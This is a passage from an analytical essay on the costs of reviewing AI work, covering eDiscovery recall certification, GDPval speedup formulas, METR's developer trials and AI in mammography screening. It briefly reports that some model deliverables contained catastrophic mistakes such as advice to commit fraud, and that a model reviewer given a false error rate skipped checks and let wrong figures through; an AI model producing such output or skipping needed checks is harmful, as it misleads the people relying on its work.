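When nobody reads a document, the firm accepts its predicted label, "irrelevant", unchecked. The four-cost formula doesn't include the cost of missing a relevant document, which the linear model counts as the loss from an undetected error. The recall target takes the place of that cost, but any target implies a value for it. If reading a document costs c and the next one in the ranking has a probability q of being relevant, finding one more relevant document costs c/q on average. Stopping makes sense only when missing a relevant document costs less than that.

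Suppose reading costs $1 per document, and by the time a review reaches 80% recall, one in 50 of the next documents is relevant. Finding another relevant document would then cost about $50, so stopping there implies that missing one costs no more than that. If only one in 200 is relevant at the same point in a harder case, continuing to 80% implies a price of nearly $200 per missed document. The same recall target can therefore imply very different prices in different lawsuits. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) suggests watching how often relevant documents turn up to judge whether further review is proportionate, which amounts to checking this price as the review proceeds.

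Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*, propose replacing the recall target with explicit prices. In their example, reading a document costs £5 and finding a relevant one saves £200 in litigation, so on those figures alone, reading should stop when the chance of relevance falls below 2.5%. They tested a fuller version, based on the decision that the documents inform, on 1,000 simulated patent searches. When the stakes of wrongly abandoning an application were high, their simplest rule required reading 3.4 documents per search and led to the right decision 89% of the time. A rule that certified recall required reading 2,148 and always led to the right decision. By their figures, the longer search would have been worth the extra expense only if reading cost about a hundredth of what they assumed.

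The patent result doesn't justify such short searches in lawsuits. One earlier invention is enough to block a patent, so finding more adds nothing. A litigant, however, owes the other side every relevant document it can reasonably find. It may also prefer that the other side never sees them, in which case it would underestimate the loss from missing one. A recall target is a crude substitute for a price, but the two sides can agree on it without agreeing on what a missed document is worth.

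### Paying to certify recall

Lawyers may also have to show that they have reached the target. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) describes how to do this with a random sample. A separate team labels the sample, and the main review continues until it has found a preset number of the sample's relevant documents. Stopping the first time the review has found 80% of them isn't valid, because checking after every batch makes the review likely to stop on a lucky result.

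| Relevant documents in the sample | Number the review must find | Documents to label if 3% are relevant |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 (100%) | about 470 |
| 30 | 28 (93%) | 1,000 |
| 129 | 111 (86%) | 4,300 |
| 457 | 380 (83%) | about 15,200 |

*Requirements for 95% confidence that recall is at least 80%.*

Fourteen is the minimum because a review with 80% recall would find all 14 only 4.4% of the time, while the chance of finding all 13 in a sample of 13 would be above 5%. A sample that small is cheap to label, but the review has to continue until it finds the last of the 14, which may be near the bottom of the ranking. In the worst of 100 simulations for a hard category in the smaller news collection, this took 152,324 document reviews in total, nearly as many as the 160,882 documents in the whole collection. Larger samples let the review stop closer to 80% recall but cost more to label. For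 this category, the worst-case cost was lowest with 129 relevant documents in the sample.

The best sample size depends on the category. For news about Algeria, only 0.24% of articles were relevant, so each relevant document in the sample required labelling about 410 irrelevant ones. The classifier was so good that the review found every relevant document within 6,400 documents, and overshooting the target could never add more than that to the review. A sample with 129 relevant documents would have required about 53,000 labels, so the minimum of 14 relevant documents was best. In most of the nine categories, though, labelling more than the minimum sample substantially reduced the worst-case cost.

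*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that nobody can certify a low number of missed documents by checking only the documents selected for review. Someone has to sample the excluded documents, and the number of labels needed grows in proportion to the number of excluded documents divided by the number of misses allowed. If the sample contains no relevant documents, 95% confidence takes about three times that ratio. For a million excluded documents, ruling out 1,000 misses takes about 3,000 labels, and ruling out 100 takes about 30,000. At $1 per label, the stricter guarantee costs $27,000 more.

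### Language models as first reviewers

A language model can judge documents from written instructions, so lawyers don't have to label thousands of training examples. *Beyond the Bar*, the first study of this approach in a live lawsuit, gave GPT-4 the kind of review protocol that lawyers already write for human reviewers. The one-off cost of writing and testing the prompt then replaces most of the training cost in phase one. But the firm has to pay to run the model on every document, including the irrelevant ones.

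The law firm Redgrave compared a language-model tool, Relativity's aiR, with a team of 24 people using an older classifier on 45,004 documents from opioid litigation. Keeling's *Results Are In* reports that aiR took 18 hours of lawyers' time and the team took 1,123 hours. An expert labelled 1,000 random documents and found 73 relevant. Judged by those labels, aiR found 88% of the relevant documents and the team found 64%. Precision, the share of selected documents that were relevant, was 29% for aiR and 39% for the team.

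These figures compare a model's unchecked selections with documents that people had read and approved. aiR's recall and precision imply that it selected about 10,000 documents. At the team's pace of 30 to 40 documents an hour, checking them all would take another 250 to 330 hours. The total would still be less than a third of 1,123 hours. But Cormack and Grossman calculate that recall would fall to 59.5% if the reviewers had the final say, which would eliminate aiR's advantage.

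The reviewers caused most of the loss. The older classifier had put 97% of the relevant documents in front of them, and they rejected about a third of those. If reviewers recognize 66% of the relevant documents they read, a review that reads 80% of the relevant documents will hand over only about 53%. The certification rule above wouldn't reveal this, because it counts a relevant document as found once somebody has read it. Cameron points out in *Gen AI TAR* that the team's routine check of the documents set aside put recall at 100%, when the random sample showed 64%. A valid check has to include documents that reviewers read and rejected.

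The expert's labels are also uncertain. After seeing aiR's reasons for disagreeing, the expert changed ten of 151 documents from irrelevant to relevant. Nobody tested whether reading such reasons could also persuade the expert to change correct labels, so some of these changes may have been wrong. The disagreement between the expert and the reviewers was within the range that earlier studies found between professional reviewers. The opposing party may never see these figures. According to DLA Piper (2026), a court that treated aiR as a form of technology-assisted review did not require detailed performance figures without evidence of a specific deficiency.

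An older method could also have avoided most of the reading. Cormack and Grossman trained a classifier on 2,000 of the human team's labels and got about the same results as aiR. They helped to develop this method, and Keeling's article appeared on the website of aiR's vendor, so both sides have an interest in the comparison. At the team's pace, 2,000 labels would take 50 to 65 hours, compared with the 18 hours spent on aiR, but at $40 an hour they would cost only $2,000 to $2,600. If the lawyer writing the prompts charges more than about $145 an hour, the labels are cheaper even without counting the cost of running the language model.

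Running the model can cost much more than the lawyer's time. ComplexDiscovery's *A Complete Analysis of the Winter 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey* (2026), based on 53 responses, identifies 11 to 50 cents per document as a competitive price range. At those prices, the opioid documents would cost between $5,000 and $22,500. Human review costs more per document. The team's 1,123 hours would cost about $45,000 at $40 an hour, or $1 per document in the collection. ComplexDiscovery's *We Wanted Smarter Legal Tech but Instead Got an Expensive Dependency* puts the recent price of human review at $1.50 to $3 per document. But people don't have to read every document if a classifier has already ranked them.

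A more accurate model can therefore raise the total cost. Jeremy Pickens of Elevate, a legal services company, makes this argument in a white paper summarized in eDiscovery Today's *More Accurate (Gen)AI Doesn’t Always Reduce Total Document Review Costs* (2026). Pickens assumes that a language model costs ten cents per document and an older classifier costs nothing. Suppose that 5% of a million documents are relevant and the target is to find 80% of them, or 40,000. If the classifier's precision is 30%, people must read about 133,000 documents to reach the target. A language model with 60% precision would halve that number. If each document costs $1 to read, this would save about $67,000, but the model would cost $100,000 to run. If 20% of the documents were relevant, the saving would be about $267,000 and the language model would be worth using. The total costs are equal when 7.5% of the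 documents are relevant.

Savings also look larger when measured against the cost of reading every document. Pickens describes a law firm that reported a 50% saving from using a language model on a collection where about 3% of the documents were relevant. With an older classifier that had 10% precision and 90% recall, people would have had to read only 27% of the collection, a saving Pickens puts at almost 70%.

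Language models can cost far less than ten cents per document. *Automating literature screening and knowledge synthesis with large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol screened titles and abstracts of research papers for 0.41 cents each, compared with an estimated 16.7 cents for a person. At 0.41 cents, the break-even point in the million-document example would fall from 7.5% relevant to 0.3%. Legal documents are often longer than abstracts, so they would cost more to process, but the gap between 0.41 and ten cents suggests that much of the current price is the vendor's charge rather than the cost of computing. Relativity announced that it would include aiR in its standard package from early 2026, so an extra document could cost a firm nothing until it uses up its allowance. Relativity declined to give figures when Cormack and Grossman asked how large the allowance was and what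 further use would cost.

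## Professional work: how review time limits the gain

A reviewer spends a minute or two on a document in a lawsuit. Many other professional tasks take hours, such as preparing a profit-and-loss statement for a concert tour or designing a machine part. Checking the result properly can also take hours, so the inspection cost, V, uses up much of the time a model could save.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, measures how well AI models do such work. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based each task on their own work and supplied a finished deliverable. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's deliverable with the human one without being told which was which. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model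 at the time, won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a win rate of 39%.

OpenAI said in its announcement that such models could complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster and more cheaply than experts. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task, while the experts took 404 minutes, about 90 times as long. But this comparison leaves out the person who has to check the quality of the model's work.

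### Trying once and trying again

Patwardhan and colleagues added that person's time in an appendix. Solving a task by hand takes S = 404 minutes, reviewing a model's deliverable takes V = 109, and running GPT-5 takes M = 4.5. They used the win rate, w, as the probability that an expert accepts the deliverable, so 1 − w takes the place of the error rate. If the expert runs the model once and redoes a rejected deliverable from scratch, the expected time is

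M + V + (1 − w)S.

For GPT-5 this is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes. The expert saves 44 of the 404 minutes the work takes without the model, and so works 1.12 times as fast.

The expert could instead run the model again after every rejection until a deliverable is good enough. Each attempt takes M + V and succeeds with probability w, so it takes 1/w attempts on average, and the expected time is

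(M + V)/w.

With GPT-5, that means 2.6 attempts and 291 minutes, for a speedup of 1.39.

| Model | Win rate | Speedup, try once then redo | Speedup, keep trying |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-5's gains are slightly larger when measured in money, at 1.18 and 1.63. Running the model cost about 76 cents per task, while an expert's time cost $361 to do the task and $86 to review.

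Retrying beats working by hand when (M + V)/w is less than S, which here means a win rate above 28%. A single attempt has the same break-even point, because it takes M + V and saves S with probability w. If attempts are independent, an expert who was right to try the model once is right to try again, no matter how many attempts have failed. With GPT-4o, each attempt takes 110 minutes and saves only about 50 on average, so each retry loses about 60 minutes on average. GPT-4o's error rate of 87.5% is above the inspection band described in the first section, which has an upper limit of 72% for these tasks.

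Attempts are unlikely to be independent, though, since a model that fails a task once will often fail it again. In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) ran GLM 5.2, a model with publicly available weights, four times on each of the 220 tasks and had another AI model compare the results with the experts' deliverables. GLM 5.2 won or tied on 58% of the tasks in the main run. The first two runs had the same outcome on 78% of tasks, compared with the roughly 51% expected if they were independent.

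This implies that when the first run fails, the second succeeds only about 27% of the time. GLM 5.2 took 23 minutes per task on average, so another attempt is worthwhile only if it has more than a 33% chance of success. The expert should therefore do the task by hand after one failure.

Experts would rarely run the same prompt twice. They would tell the model what was wrong, which should raise its chance of success. Patwardhan and colleagues also expect later reviews to be quicker, because the expert already knows the task. If every review after the first took an hour, the speedup from retrying with GPT-5 would rise from 1.39 to 1.88 at the same win rate. GLM 5.2 got no feedback between its repeated runs, so those runs are more useful for testing the formula's assumption than for predicting what an expert could achieve.

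### What a failed draft costs to repair

Both formulas assume that a rejected deliverable is worthless. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo instead lets the repair take anywhere from no time to as long as a full redo. With one try, GPT-5's speedup then lies between 1.12, which is OpenAI's published estimate, and 3.56.

The next table fills in the range, using GPT-5's running time and several win rates.

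| Repair cost, as a share of a full redo | w = 39% | w = 60% | w = 80% | w = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.56 | 3.56 | 3.56 | 3.56 |
| A quarter | 2.31 | 2.63 | 3.02 | 3.56 |
| Half | 1.71 | 2.08 | 2.63 | 3.56 |
| Full redo | 1.12 | 1.47 | 2.08 | 3.56 |

*Speedup with one try.*

Only the failure rate multiplied by the time needed to fix a failure matters, so a model whose failures take half as long to fix is as useful as one that fails half as often. Counting wins on a benchmark doesn't distinguish between these two improvements.

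No entry exceeds 3.56, because the expert reviews every deliverable. Even a perfect model that answered instantly would leave 109 minutes of review, which limits the speedup to 404/109, or about 3.7. Lijo compares this ceiling to Amdahl's law in computing, which says that the part of a job that cannot be sped up limits the speedup of the whole. At GPT-5's win rate, the speedup is still far below the ceiling. If failures need a full redo, each percentage point added to the win rate saves about four minutes, so halving the review time saves as much as adding 13 or 14 points. Once the win rate nears 100%, almost all further time savings must come from faster review.

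The ceiling holds V fixed, but a sensible reviewer checks less as a model improves. Lijo calculates how much less, using the detection curve from the discussion of GPT-3, in which κ is the average time needed to find an error. Checking isn't worthwhile if the error rate is below κ/(E − R). Above this threshold, the best checking time is κ times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the error rate to the threshold. If κ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes and a missed error counts as 600 minutes, the threshold is 0.85%, and each tenfold fall in the error rate saves 11.5 minutes of checking.

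A reviewer who follows this rule lets errors through at a rate of 0.85%, however often the model is wrong. A better model therefore saves time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate until the model is accurate enough to go unchecked.

Nobody has measured κ for GDPval. Suppose it is 30 minutes, and 109 minutes is the right amount of checking for a model that fails 61% of the time. A model that fails 6.1% of the time would then need only 40 minutes of checking, and the ceiling would rise from 3.6 to about nine. The limit of 3.7 therefore applies only if experts keep reviewing as thoroughly as the GDPval graders did.

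Cutting review time is risky if the reviewer misjudges the error rate. In Lijo's example with κ = 5, someone who thinks a very unreliable model is ten times more reliable than it is appears to save about 12 minutes per task, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once missed errors are counted. Someone who thinks it is ten times less reliable than it is loses only seven minutes, so, as with overconfident scores, trusting the model too much is worse than trusting it too little.

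### Giving the review to another model

Having a second AI model do the reviewing would remove the limit on the person's speedup. Lijo tested this by having Claude Sonnet 5.5 check one-page briefs containing nine figures from three companies' financial filings. Some briefs had one figure deliberately made wrong. The prompt assigned three minutes to each lookup in the filings and ten hours to each missed error, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs were wrong.

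When the prompt gave the true error rate, 96% of the reviews covered either every line or none. At an error rate of 2%, three in four covered none, and at 10% or more, all of them covered every line. This is close to the all-or-none rule that Deming taught manufacturers, although a partial check was useful here because a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors.

In another test, 30% of the briefs were wrong but the prompt gave the rate as 3%. The reviewer then looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. When the prompt gave the true rate, no briefs went out with a wrong figure. Using the prompt's time values for checks and errors, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes of losses from errors. A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified hardly helped. The experiment covers one model on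 one narrow task, but it suggests that people still need to measure the error rate when they hand the review to a model.

Review can also be unnecessary. The smaller model that drafted the briefs, Claude Haiku 5.5, made no mistakes of its own in 140 attempts. Having Sonnet check Haiku's drafts caught no errors, cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the briefs alone, and took 3.2 times as long.

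### How good the inputs are

The GDPval results depend on how well V, w and S describe ordinary work. The 109 minutes used for V is how long graders took when they first saw a task, and ordinary review could take more or less time. Graders had to read the request and the reference files and rank at least two deliverables, whereas an expert reviewing a model's work would usually know the task already and have only one deliverable to read. But a grader can rank two spreadsheets without tracing every number, which someone about to sign one of them ought to do.

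The 404 minutes for S comes from the professionals' own estimates, which other experts checked. Another table in *GDPval* gives an average of 9.49 hours for the same 220 tasks, which would raise GPT-5's speedups to 1.24 and 1.96 and the ceiling from 3.7 to 5.2. The formulas also leave out the review that a human's deliverable would often get. If a supervisor spent 109 minutes on that review, adding it to the 404 minutes would give speedups of 1.20 and 1.76.

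Calculating the speedup from averages also overstates it. Models won most often on tasks of under two hours and less often as tasks got longer, so the tasks an expert has to redo are longer than average. Suppose half the tasks take two hours and have a win rate of 50%, and the other half take about 11.5 hours and have a win rate of 28%. The averages are still 404 minutes and 39%, but the speedup from one try falls from 1.12 to 1.03.

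The win rate is the most doubtful input, because a deliverable can lose to an expert's and still be good enough to use. When other experts rated a sample of GPT-5's losing deliverables, they judged about 29% to be bad or worse, about half to be acceptable but weaker than the human version, and 23% to be better than it. If only the bad ones need redoing, the failure rate drops from 61% to about 18%, and one try gives a speedup of 2.2.

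About 3% of the losing deliverables contained catastrophic mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. These deliverables made up nearly 2% of everything GPT-5 produced. If review served only to catch them, spending 109 minutes on each task would be worthwhile if each catastrophe did damage equivalent to more than about 100 hours of work. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which can be far higher in some fields.

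The formulas also assume that reviewers never make mistakes, although GDPval's graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time. Imperfect review lets through more bad work when the expert keeps asking the model for new drafts, because each draft is another chance to miss a failure. If reviewers caught 90% of GPT-5's failures and never rejected a good deliverable, 6% of the finished work would be bad if the expert tried the model once and redid rejected work by hand, and 13.5% would be bad if the expert retried the model until a draft was accepted.

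Finally, GDPval's prompts are unusually complete. When the researchers cut them to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. In an office, somebody has to supply those details, and the formulas don't include the cost of doing so.

### Newer models

GPT-5 is well behind the best current models. With GLM 5.2's 58% success rate, one try gives a speedup of 1.34, or 1.45 if the expert does something else while the model runs for 23 minutes. Trying a second time before redoing the task by hand would lower the 1.34 to 1.30, given how often the model fails twice. Some of the gain over GPT-5 may come from the scoring method. Zeinali and colleagues counted ties as successes, and their AI judge agreed with human experts on only 23 of 32 comparisons.

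*APEX Benchmarks*, a leaderboard from Mercor, which builds tests with professional experts, lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5% on investment banking, law and consulting tasks that take people several hours. The tasks and scoring differ from GDPval's, but if experts accepted 75.5% of the model's GDPval deliverables, and it ran as fast as GPT-5, one try would give a speedup of about 1.9.

An employer's standard may be stricter than a benchmark's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. A model that misses that standard can still produce some usable work, but if an expert had to reject every deliverable, trying the model first would make each GDPval task take 28% longer than doing it by hand.

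### Experts who used AI

These speedups are all calculated, but Zeinali and colleagues also had timings for experts who did the 220 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Opus 4.7 in a chat window. The times cover prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. After weighting by occupation, the experts with AI took about 23% less time than those without, a speedup of 1.3.

That is near the bottom of Lijo's range for GPT-5, although the models were newer. Different people did the tasks with and without AI, so differences in their ability or speed could explain part of the gap. The experts with AI may also have used some of the time they saved to improve their work. GLM 5.2 matched their deliverables only about half as often as it matched those of experts working alone.

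AI can also make work faster but less accurate. Lijo reanalyses an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a business problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and got it right 84.5% of the time. Those who had GPT-4 and some training in prompting took 26.2 minutes and got it right 60% of the time. Using the model was worthwhile only if the harm from a wrong answer was equivalent to less than about 47 minutes of work, which is not much longer than solving the problem without AI.

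### METR's trial with software developers

The best-known measurement of time saved at work is the randomized trial by Becker and colleagues at METR. They recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours each. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

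The 19% slowdown has a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had predicted a time saving of 24%, economists 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

Review time explains only part of this loss. A task that takes 100 minutes by hand took about 119 with AI. Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took about 11 of those minutes, and waiting for it took about 5. Without either, the task would still have taken about 103 minutes. The review figure probably leaves out some checking, because the researchers counted testing and debugging separately. But the developers also accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so they must have spent a good deal of time asking for code they then threw away.

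The developers were also hard for the AI to outperform. They lost more time on familiar kinds of task, which they could presumably solve quickly themselves and where the AI lacked knowledge they had never written down. Becker and colleagues say their results are compatible with large gains on new projects or in unfamiliar code.

The trial also shows why the maximum possible speedup is a poor forecast of the actual one. If reviewing and waiting were the only limits, spending 16 minutes out of 100 on them would allow a sixfold speedup. The developers instead slowed down because they often had to do the work themselves after trying the AI, and because they kept using it when it didn't help. They were allowed to work without AI on any task, but they believed it was saving them time.

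Lijo reanalysed the trial's published data and found that the size of the slowdown depends on the choice of average. The 19% figure averages the ratios between times, so it describes a typical task. Total hours rose by more, 24%, because times varied more when the developers used AI. A cost model adds up minutes, so the 24% figure is more relevant to a manager. Lijo's method for small samples also slightly widens the interval around the 19% figure, so that it just includes zero.

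The same data cannot show how often AI helped, because no developer did the same task both with and without it. The results are consistent with AI having saved time on anywhere from 3% to 82% of tasks. A developer who could tell in advance which tasks AI would speed up might therefore have saved time even in this trial.

The extra time did not clearly improve the code either. After colleagues had reviewed the work, the developers spent 14.9 minutes per task on corrections if they had used AI and 9.7 minutes if they had not, although the difference could be due to chance.

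### Why the later trial is hard to read

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together worked on more than 800 tasks. The estimated time saving was 18% for the original developers and 4% for the new ones, with an interval for the new developers from a 15% saving to a 9% loss. Both estimates are uncertain enough that AI may have made no difference.

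METR thinks both figures probably understate the gain, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The drop in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. One developer finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI.

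Missing tasks can greatly change the result. If the new developers held back a fifth of their work, and AI would have halved the time for that part, their true saving would be about 13% instead of 4%. METR has no measurements for the missing tasks, so it can't make this correction. It thinks AI likely sped up developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

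The item of work was also hard to define in the trial, because some developers chose different kinds of task when they had AI. Some also said that the quality of their finished work, including how many tests and how much documentation they wrote, depended on whether they could use it. The times with and without AI are therefore not always for the same work. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, fixed tasks for everyone, and assigning each developer to work either always or never with AI. Fixed tasks would stop developers from holding work back, but they would remove the familiar, long-running projects that made the first trial realistic.

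Company records avoid the problem of volunteers but have no comparison group. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual developers produced more with AI, but code review time and the number of bugs per developer grew several times faster than output. Colleagues do much of that review, and their time would not appear in a measurement of how quickly the code's author finished.

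## Radiology: false alarms, missed disease and rare errors

A radiologist who reads a screening mammogram (an X-ray of the breasts of a woman without symptoms) either clears the woman or recalls her for more tests, and the two possible errors have very different consequences. Recalling a healthy woman is a false alarm, which leads to more imaging, usually anxiety, and sometimes a biopsy, in which a doctor removes tissue for testing. Clearing a woman who has cancer delays her treatment. False alarms barely changed the result for the invoices, but in screening almost everyone is healthy, so even a low false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than there are cancers.

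### What each error costs

*Economics of AI and human task sharing for decision making* (Ahsen, Ayvaci and colleagues, 2025) estimates these costs for a US healthcare organization that wants to screen as cheaply as possible.

| Cost | US dollars |
|---|---|
| AI reading of a mammogram | 6 to 43 |
| Radiologist's reading | 167 |
| Follow-up after a recall | 1,224 to 2,612 |
| Missed cancer | 756,156 to 1,157,866 |

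Ahsen and colleagues set the cost of a missed cancer at the average compensation in malpractice claims, adjusted for inflation. They guessed the AI's cost per mammogram by dividing the prize money from a contest to build such systems by the number of mammograms in the test.

The radiologists in the contest data caught 85.6% of cancers and recalled 9.5% of healthy women. About 127 women in every 100,000 have cancer, so at these rates radiologists would find 109 cancers, miss 18, and raise 9,488 false alarms, or 87 for each cancer found. At the lower prices, the false alarms cost $11.6 million and the missed cancers $13.8 million. The totals are similar because false alarms are far more common, though one miss costs over 600 times as much as one false alarm.

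Both prices are open to question. Ahsen and colleagues define the cost of a miss as an expected cost that allows for the chance that the patient sues, but they use the average payout, as if every missed cancer led to one. If only one in ten did, the cheapest policy would be to read no mammograms, because missing every cancer would cost $96 per woman in payouts and a reading costs $167. No health service would accept that policy, because the payout stands in for the harm to the patient, but nobody calculated it from that harm. The price of a false alarm covers only the follow-up. If a healthy woman's worry and lost time were valued at $500 per false alarm, false alarms would cost another $47 per mammogram.

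### Radiologist, AI or both

Ahsen and colleagues compare three strategies. A radiologist can read every mammogram. An AI system can replace the radiologist, recalling every woman whose risk score is above a threshold. In the third strategy, which they call delegation, the AI clears the women with the lowest scores and leaves the rest to a radiologist.

The linear model gives the threshold for delegation. The AI's output is "healthy", the radiologist's reading is the inspection, and follow-up is the repair. With f as the share of healthy women whom the radiologist recalls, a reading is worth its cost when

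pd(E − R) > V + (1 − p)fR.

At the lower prices, having a radiologist read the scan is worthwhile when the cancer risk is above 0.044%, or about one in 2,300. Without false alarms, the threshold would be 0.026%, so taking false alarms into account makes it sensible to leave considerably more women to the AI. The calculation assumes that radiologists are equally good at finding cancers whatever the AI's score. A faint cancer that the AI scores low is probably hard for a radiologist to see too, which would raise the threshold further.

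To test the strategies, the researchers used the contest's 25,657 mammograms and the scores of 18 AI systems, and repeatedly drew samples with a realistic share of cancers. Delegation to the best system was cheapest. With low AI prices and payouts, it cost $343.69 per mammogram, compared with $497.92 for radiologists alone, a saving of 31% (the abstract gives 30.1%). With high AI prices and payouts, it cost $456.53 instead of $553.10, a saving of 17.5%, and only the four best systems were worth using.

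These savings are probably overestimated. The researchers chose each threshold and calculated its cost on the same samples. If the threshold missed an extra 7% of cancers on new mammograms, the smaller saving would disappear. The $167 is also described as the cost of a digital mammogram read by a radiologist, so it may include the cost of taking the image, which the AI doesn't avoid. If reading accounted for only $40 of the $167 and the AI cleared two-thirds of the women, the saving would shrink by about $85 per mammogram.

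The cheapest strategy depends on the quality of the AI and the costs of error. As the AI improves, the cheapest strategy usually changes from radiologists alone to delegation, and then to full automation. Where cancer is rare and radiologists are not very accurate, it can go straight from radiologists alone to full automation. Better radiologists raise the standard the AI has to meet. A cheaper AI favours delegation over radiologists alone. Lower payouts favour delegation over both alternatives, because the AI can then clear more women.

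Courts could also treat AI and radiologists differently. If a cancer missed by the AI cost twice as much as one missed by a radiologist, the threshold for a human reading would fall from 0.044% to about 0.020%, so the AI would clear fewer women. Ahsen and colleagues suggest that lawmakers could use stricter liability for machines to keep people involved.

Delegation looks less attractive in studies that count health as well as money. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* measures benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to one year in full health. In one scenario, a radiologist and an AI system read every mammogram. In another, the AI alone read the low-risk ones. The second scenario saved about €20,900 more but gained 3.6 fewer QALYs. That is a saving of about €5,800 for each QALY lost, less than rich countries usually pay to gain one.

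Full automation has the opposite problem in *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore*. AI alone missed 85 cancers, compared with 144 under conventional double reading, but it raised 4,097 false alarms and added 1.35 million Singapore dollars to the total cost, or about 23,000 Singapore dollars for each extra cancer found. At Ahsen's prices, that would be well worth paying, but the clinics would still need room for the follow-up appointments.

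### Proofreading reports

False alarms can make up most of the cost even when each one takes only seconds to dismiss. *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared three language-model systems on 1,000 radiology reports. The systems looked for mistakes such as a finding on the left side that the summary puts on the right. The first system used a single prompt. The second added a cheap model that stripped out headers and other irrelevant text beforehand. The third kept that step but used separate prompts to find possible errors and to recheck them.

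Radiologists in the US earn about $284 an hour, so Kim and colleagues priced a 30-second review of a flagged report at $2.37.

| System | Reports flagged | Real errors | Model cost | Review cost | Total per real error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 192 | 12 | $9.72 | $455 | $39 |
| With clean-up | 164 | 13 | $6.85 | $389 | $30 |
| With clean-up and recheck | 88 | 14 | $5.57 | $209 | $15 |

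*Costs per 1,000 reports.*

The models account for about 2% or 3% of the total cost. In the best system, 74 of the 88 flags were false, and dismissing them cost $175 of the $214. A hospital could pay 46 times as much to run that system and still spend no more than it would with the single prompt. Using a cheaper model can raise the total cost. When the researchers replaced OpenAI's o3 with the smaller o4-mini in the third system, the share of flags that were real fell from 16% to 8%. That implies about 60 more flags, which would cost $142 to review, while even a free model would save only $5.57.

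The review times are assumed, and a fixed time per flag favours the third system. Its remaining false alarms were harder to judge, because they mostly concerned acceptable rewordings or contradictions that the report didn't support. If each took 66 seconds instead of 30, the saving over the first system would disappear. The number of errors that all three systems missed is unknown, because reviewers checked only the flagged reports.

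False alarms also cost more per real error found as errors become rarer. If the reports had contained half as many errors and the third system had raised the same 74 false alarms, each real error would have cost $28 to find instead of $15. Reviewers who see many false flags may also start to ignore flags, which would lower the detection rate.

### Rare targets are easier to miss

In a 2005 experiment, Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target and varied how often it appeared. Participants missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022). When targets are rare, people seem to stop searching sooner and to want more evidence before they report one.

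Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether experts at work miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a US hospital. Even with the additions, only about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 added cases in one session, so half the cases showed cancer, and they missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

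The radiologists knew that the second session was an experiment, so rarity wasn't the only difference. But people presumably try harder when the patients seem real, and the pattern matches the laboratory results. False alarms moved the other way, from 20% in the clinic to 27% in the second session, although that difference could be due to chance.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other things didn't change reliably. Professionals and novices didn't differ reliably. The average effect may be an overestimate, because small studies reported bigger shifts than large ones, which can happen when journals prefer striking results. The shift was also larger when people learned after each image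 whether they had been right. Radiologists seldom get such quick feedback, so laboratory studies that provide it may overstate the problem in clinics.

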